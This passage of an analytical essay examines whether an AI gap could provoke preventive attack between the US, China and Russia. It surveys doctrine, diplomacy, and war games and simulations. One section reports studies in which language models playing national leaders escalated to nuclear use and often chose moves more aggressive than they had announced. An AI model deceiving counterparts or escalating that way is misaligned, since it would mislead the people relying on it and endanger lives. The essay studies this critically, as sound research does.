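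The nuclear doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if an enemy acts against important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack on Russia's command networks could qualify, whether or not it involved AI. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, and American plans to destroy missiles before launch. Both governments say in writing that they fear for their ability to retaliate, but they mostly blame missile defence and precision weapons rather than AI.

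The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* describes Russia as competing with China and the United States over AI-backed weapons. This is evidence that Russia is interested in military AI, but not that it fears someone else's AGI will end its independence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, as does Delaney, that Russia has a strong motive for sabotage because its AI industry is weak. They may well be right, but statements to that effect from Russian officials would be better evidence.

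### The American fear of coming second

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), to fund a Manhattan Project-scale effort to reach AGI first. White House science office director Michael Kratsios told senators in September 2025 that the "comfortable" American lead of 2020 had shrunk significantly by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly on AI was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

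Some of the American rhetoric is about ordinary competition. The administration's main AI plan is called *Winning the Race*, but NIPP (2026), a hawkish research institute, complains that it mentions China only twice and never discusses Beijing's political aims. Hegseth's strategy is about getting AI to soldiers quickly, and Kratsios wanted to sell American chips and software abroad. A Chinese reader who saw only the slogans might reasonably imagine more threatening goals.

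The stronger belief, that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate for good, spread through Washington after ChatGPT's release. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in American policy circles, along with the expectation that AGI would come soon and suddenly. Earlier, in 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, held an exercise on how an AI race with China might go, with outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars and perhaps AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*.

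American policy has partly matched what officials say. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as one half of a strategy, the other being to build up American computing power and reach AGI first. The restrictions have cost American companies a lot of sales, so they are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, though they also serve other purposes, such as denying chips to the Chinese army.

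Beall (2025) told a House committee that countries can only survive a superintelligence race, not win it, and that the United States should compete hard with China but be open to a treaty if both sides could verify it. In June 2026 a House member proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department wasn't ready.

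The people who would advise a president seem unsure what to believe. A group at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and experts for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), and none was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, thought the effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed the technology.

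Pruet and colleagues give their own example of what might go wrong. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem, not a prediction. They also list preemption among the matters that could depend on whether computing power becomes a decisive national resource. OpenAI has an interest in people thinking its products could change the balance of power, but the doubts it recorded don't serve that interest well.

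### Preparing for a Chinese breakthrough

In most discussions of preventive attack, the United States is the target. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what Americans might do if China developed AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who once worked on the Obama administration's national security staff, raises the possibility of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, though he doesn't think AGI is the main goal of Chinese policy.

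Stokes wants the government to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes as ways to stop China, including strikes before the AGI is finished. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Bombing data centres would be the last resort and "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The report asks officials to prepare the option and weigh the risk of a general war, though several headlines made it sound like a call to bomb China.

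At an online event in early September, Stokes said agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He said earlier policymakers had learned how nuclear weapons worked and could then "work backwards from the science to the policy implications".

A government that has decided in calm conditions what would count as proof is less likely to attack on a rumour. But the same preparation gives it a list of targets and gets its officials used to the idea of attacking. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. There is a precedent for attacking data centres, since Iran hit Amazon's in the Gulf during its war with the United States in 2026.

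China's state-run Global Times responded quickly with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism. The editorial emphasized Stokes's time in the White House and a CNAS founder's later role as a senior official, and suggested that the idea could become government policy. It also quoted Stokes's remark about working backwards as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along, and left out the comparison with nuclear weapons.

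Global Times treated contingency planning by CNAS, a think tank, as a guide to American intentions. Americans make the same mistake when they treat an article by two Chinese professors as a statement of Beijing's plans. But CNAS is close to the US government, so its report is fairly good evidence that people with access to power think a preventive strike is worth discussing, though not that any president has considered one.

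### What the two governments have agreed

President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, saw this as an important point of agreement, though both countries show signs of bringing AI further into their nuclear systems. Neither has said exactly what human control means. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes nuclear states for having no agreed definitions and holding no sustained talks on how to apply the principle.

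A leader with 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would have only formal control over the decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch.

Later meetings produced more discussion of AI than written agreement. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS (2026). In May 2026 they told their officials to set up a channel on AI. After their September meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

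The results of the November meetings in Shenzhen that Trump, Xi and Putin announced included nothing on AI in nuclear arsenals, according to Al Bayan. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, Clubic reported. That would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America, reporting on the talks, found no such agreement in any written statement, so for now the only evidence for it is Bessent's statement. China's account said, more vaguely, that AI should always remain under human control.

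More specific proposals have come from experts in an unofficial dialogue that American and Chinese institutes have held since 2019. The Straits Times reports proposals from September 2026 by two of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on AI attacking those systems on its own, a shared definition of human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

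If an American AI agent got into a Chinese command network by mistake, a hotline would at least let US officials tell China within minutes that it was an accident, though China would still have to decide whether to believe them. These measures all deal with accidents and fast-moving crises, so they would do little to reduce fear of a slow shift in power.

### Why public statements may mislead

A Chinese researcher who writes that American AI threatens China's missiles may be sincere but may also want a bigger budget, as the US Air Force did in 1960. Chinese academics who talk to American reporters know that officials in Washington will read their comments, and may hope to encourage American restraint or to justify China's build-up.

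But China has a good reason to keep quiet about such doubts, because admitting them weakens its deterrent. Military researchers who admit in Chinese journals that the country's forces may be vulnerable are therefore probably addressing their own superiors rather than trying to impress Washington, which makes them somewhat more believable. The silence of senior leaders is hard to interpret, because they may feel secure or may think it unwise to admit that they don't.

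Publication in an official outlet shows only that the editors found the argument acceptable. *PLA Daily* checks its articles against military and party positions, but it also prints debate, and a major general's views on AGI do not determine the Rocket Force's orders. American companies and officials have their own interest in promoting the idea of a race.

History suggests that the public record is more likely to understate this kind of fear than to exaggerate it. Most of the American talk of preventive war that Trachtenberg found was in the archives, and outsiders learned of the KGB's RYAN programme mainly from a spy. If a Chinese or Russian leader were seriously afraid of American AGI today, the evidence would probably be secret too.

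## War games and simulations

Governments discuss preventive attack in secret, so researchers sometimes use war games to study how such discussions might go. Players take the roles of leaders, receive reports about an imaginary crisis and decide what to do. The organisers can see which arguments persuade the players and what the players fail to consider. But participants know that nobody will die, and the players are rarely the people who would make the real decision. Several recent games used language models as players.

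### Officials and experts as players

Breakwater, which RAND describes in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), simulates the choices the United States and China might make while both are unsure how AI is progressing. RAND calls its findings initial observations, so they are better for suggesting how the rivalry might become unstable than for estimating how likely that is. Simulating both countries is an advantage, since many games cover only American choices. But an American playing China may assume that Chinese leaders have the same fears as Americans.

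*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in RAND's Day After AGI exercises. All the players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. American intelligence told them that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had just reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

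The players disagreed about how valuable it would be to reach AGI first, and this shaped their advice. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

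This result fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that the danger of attack depends on how large and lasting leaders expect the advantage to be. It doesn't show that the belief caused the aggressive advice, because players brought their beliefs with them. A person who already distrusts China may be more likely both to believe in a decisive advantage and to recommend harsh measures. To test whether the belief itself affects the advice, the organisers could give some groups an intelligence report saying the advantage would last and others a report saying it would not.

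Two Moonshots is also better evidence about the United States than about a trailing state. Its players advised a country that had a large nuclear arsenal and a company that might already have won the AI race. Chinese officials who feared that their missiles were vulnerable might reason differently.

Six runs are too few to estimate how often a government would choose force. Even if the true rate were 39 per cent, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of six groups would recommend an attack. RAND has run many more exercises since. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions by October 2025, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Pooling the results would not give a probability of war, though, because the scenarios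 differ and RAND runs the games to prepare people for such crises rather than to predict them.

Robot Insurgency, another scenario in the series, is about an attack of uncertain origin. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in *Infinite Potential*, a separate report with the same main title. Players again advised the president, and working out who was responsible was central to choosing a response. They weren't deciding whether to attack a rival's AI, but a government whose AI project had been sabotaged would also need to identify the attacker.

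In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to AGI, teams can act against each other. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The players chose the export ban, but the moderator decided what it would lead to. Another moderator might have ruled that China would build its own chips, which would have made the ban look safe. The game is therefore stronger evidence that well-informed people will try to hold back a rival's AI than it is that doing so leads to war. Over many sessions, players have also used cyberwarfare widely, especially for espionage, and have found it hard to cooperate. Sabotage was also common in the exercises David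 Abecassis described in his essay on MAIM.

Players seem to choose sabotage readily, at least when the game offers it as a move, and perhaps more readily than officials would. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who analyse wars and deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn that games give people a strong bias towards action. A real president often waits for better intelligence, but someone who has given up an afternoon to play out a crisis doesn't want to spend it waiting.

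### Asking the public

Survey experiments can reach far more people than war games. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the change in the story or from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz used this method to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing.

An experiment by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, published in 2013, deals more directly with preventive attack. They asked British and American adults whether they would support bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. This agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of highly autocratic governments.

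The target in that experiment had no nuclear weapons yet, so respondents didn't have to weigh losing their own cities. An experiment about AI would also have to explain what a decisive AI advantage means, whereas most people already have a rough idea of what a nuclear bomb does. Respondents' answers might depend mainly on how frightening the researchers made the advantage sound. That effect would still be worth measuring, because a government seeking public support for an attack would also choose how to describe the advantage.

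### Language models as leaders

Two studies from 2024 tested whether language models would escalate an international crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was framed.

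Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran longer games between three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two imaginary nuclear superpowers through seven kinds of crisis, including a dispute over an alliance, a struggle for resources and mutual fear of a first strike.

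On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move of its own and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents and disobedience, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move it had changed.

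In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn alliance crisis in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The table below shows the results for each model, and its nuclear columns give the share of a model's games in which it went at least that far.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
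|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the accident rule made an already extreme move worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

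Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In open-ended games it was restrained, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time, and it won six of the eight against other models. If its six wins had fallen at random among those 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended ones only about 3 per cent of the time. But Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

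A deadline in these games resembles the trailing state's fear that the gap is about to become permanent. A player that is behind when time runs out has lost for good, so it has little reason to hold back on the last turn. Leaders who equate second place with extinction would be in a similar position. But the deadline was a fixed rule for the models, whereas a real government would have only an estimate and could hope it was wrong. A player whose only goal is to win also loses no more if its imaginary country is destroyed than in any other defeat.

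Deception was common, and models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude was mostly reliable when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once it was choosing nuclear moves. Its opponents had the record of earlier turns but did not adjust.

Payne's most dramatic example is less clearly one of deception. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign against Gemini, which had come to expect bluffs. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. But on the final turn it announced a nuclear campaign of exactly the size it chose, and the accident rule turned that into all-out war. Gemini seems to have made the more familiar mistake of ignoring a threat because earlier ones were empty. Leaders could make the same mistake about a trailing state that had complained about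 American AI for years.

The scenarios about a rising and a declining power most resemble an AI gap. In all of these games, Payne found models reasoning that an opportunity was closing and that they should act before the balance shifted. He counts this as strong support for theories of power transition. However, the instructions had told models that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted the phrase when explaining its moves. The result therefore shows that models use such a premise when given it, but not that they would infer it from ambiguous reports about a rival's data centres. Even with the premise, GPT-5.2 stayed fairly restrained in these scenarios and lost all three of its games against other models.

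### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson expected the same aggression in their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. But in the first version, where the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

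This suggests that the goal mattered more than the weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference was responsible. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the menu separately. The experiment would be cheap, and until someone does it, the 95 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

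Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay League and Dawson discuss, blame the training data instead. Models learn from a great deal of writing about threats and nuclear strategy and much less about how crises calm down. Consistent with this, in a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson describe, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. If Panda and Reddie are right, a model that plays a trailing state may launch a preventive attack because strategists have written so much about preventive attack. The result would then reflect Cold War theory and couldn't serve as an independent test of it.

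Running more games with the same model would measure its tendencies more precisely but wouldn't show whether human leaders share them. Using several models helps a little, but most were trained on much of the same text. Payne's results also might not hold for later models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, tests frontier models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as on escalation.

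The Heritage Foundation (2026) held an exercise with human players, then trained a language model on the results and used it to generate more games. It concluded that using nuclear weapons within a region would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange. The simulated games don't independently confirm the human one, because the model had learned from it and Heritage had also built its own theory into the model's instructions. The exercise wasn't about an AI gap either, but its conclusion would matter to a government considering a limited strike and hoping it would not escalate.

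All these simulations with AI players test how models behave as leaders in a crisis, so they are weak evidence of whether a human leader would attack over a gap in AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which involved nuclear decisions. It argues that the greater danger is leaders who think that falling behind in AI means losing all power to act, and who misjudge how far behind they are.

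People will probably keep control of the launch decision, but models could still influence the advice they receive. In the incident with the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report, so they couldn't have chosen to discount it. An aide who asks a model how to respond to a rival's breakthrough might likewise pass on the answer without saying that it came from a model. Whether models lean towards escalation therefore matters even if nobody ever puts one in charge.

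### What Cold War games could show

American officials and strategists played many crisis games during the Cold War, and most were far more cautious than Payne's models. Schelling ran games about Berlin in 1961, and one of his colleagues thought the most striking result was that they couldn't get a fight started. The political scientist Reid Pauly later studied about two dozen American games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none.

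Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in Proud Prophet, a secret game in June 1983 that used real war plans. Americans played both sides. According to Paul Bracken, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes, the Soviet side answered with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the first simulated exchanges.

Nobody can say which of these games was more realistic, because no real crisis has gone that far. The caution of most players is consistent with the historical record, but they may have been cautious partly because they knew that colleagues and superiors were watching. The same problem would affect any game about AI and nuclear war. RAND doesn't claim to have solved it with ROMANCER, a newer simulation of nuclear crises inspired by one of its models from the 1970s. ROMANCER lets analysts vary their assumptions about how leaders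 think and see how the results change, but RAND says it isn't meant to predict the behaviour of particular leaders.

Games about smaller wars could be checked against events. In September 1964 senior American officials played SIGMA II, which suggested that bombing North Vietnam would fail to break its will and would draw the United States in further. The government began its main bombing campaign the following March, and the game proved largely right. A single success doesn't prove the method reliable, and this one had very little effect. Officials who have seen a game end badly may still think they would play it better.

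Schelling also valued games because people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think, and an opponent will sometimes do one of those things. The most useful result of Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, came when players faced a company claiming AGI and an intelligence report giving China 12 months. The players found that they needed a way to tell quickly whether such claims were true and whether the advantage would last. A government could start building that capability now, without knowing how likely anyone is to attack.
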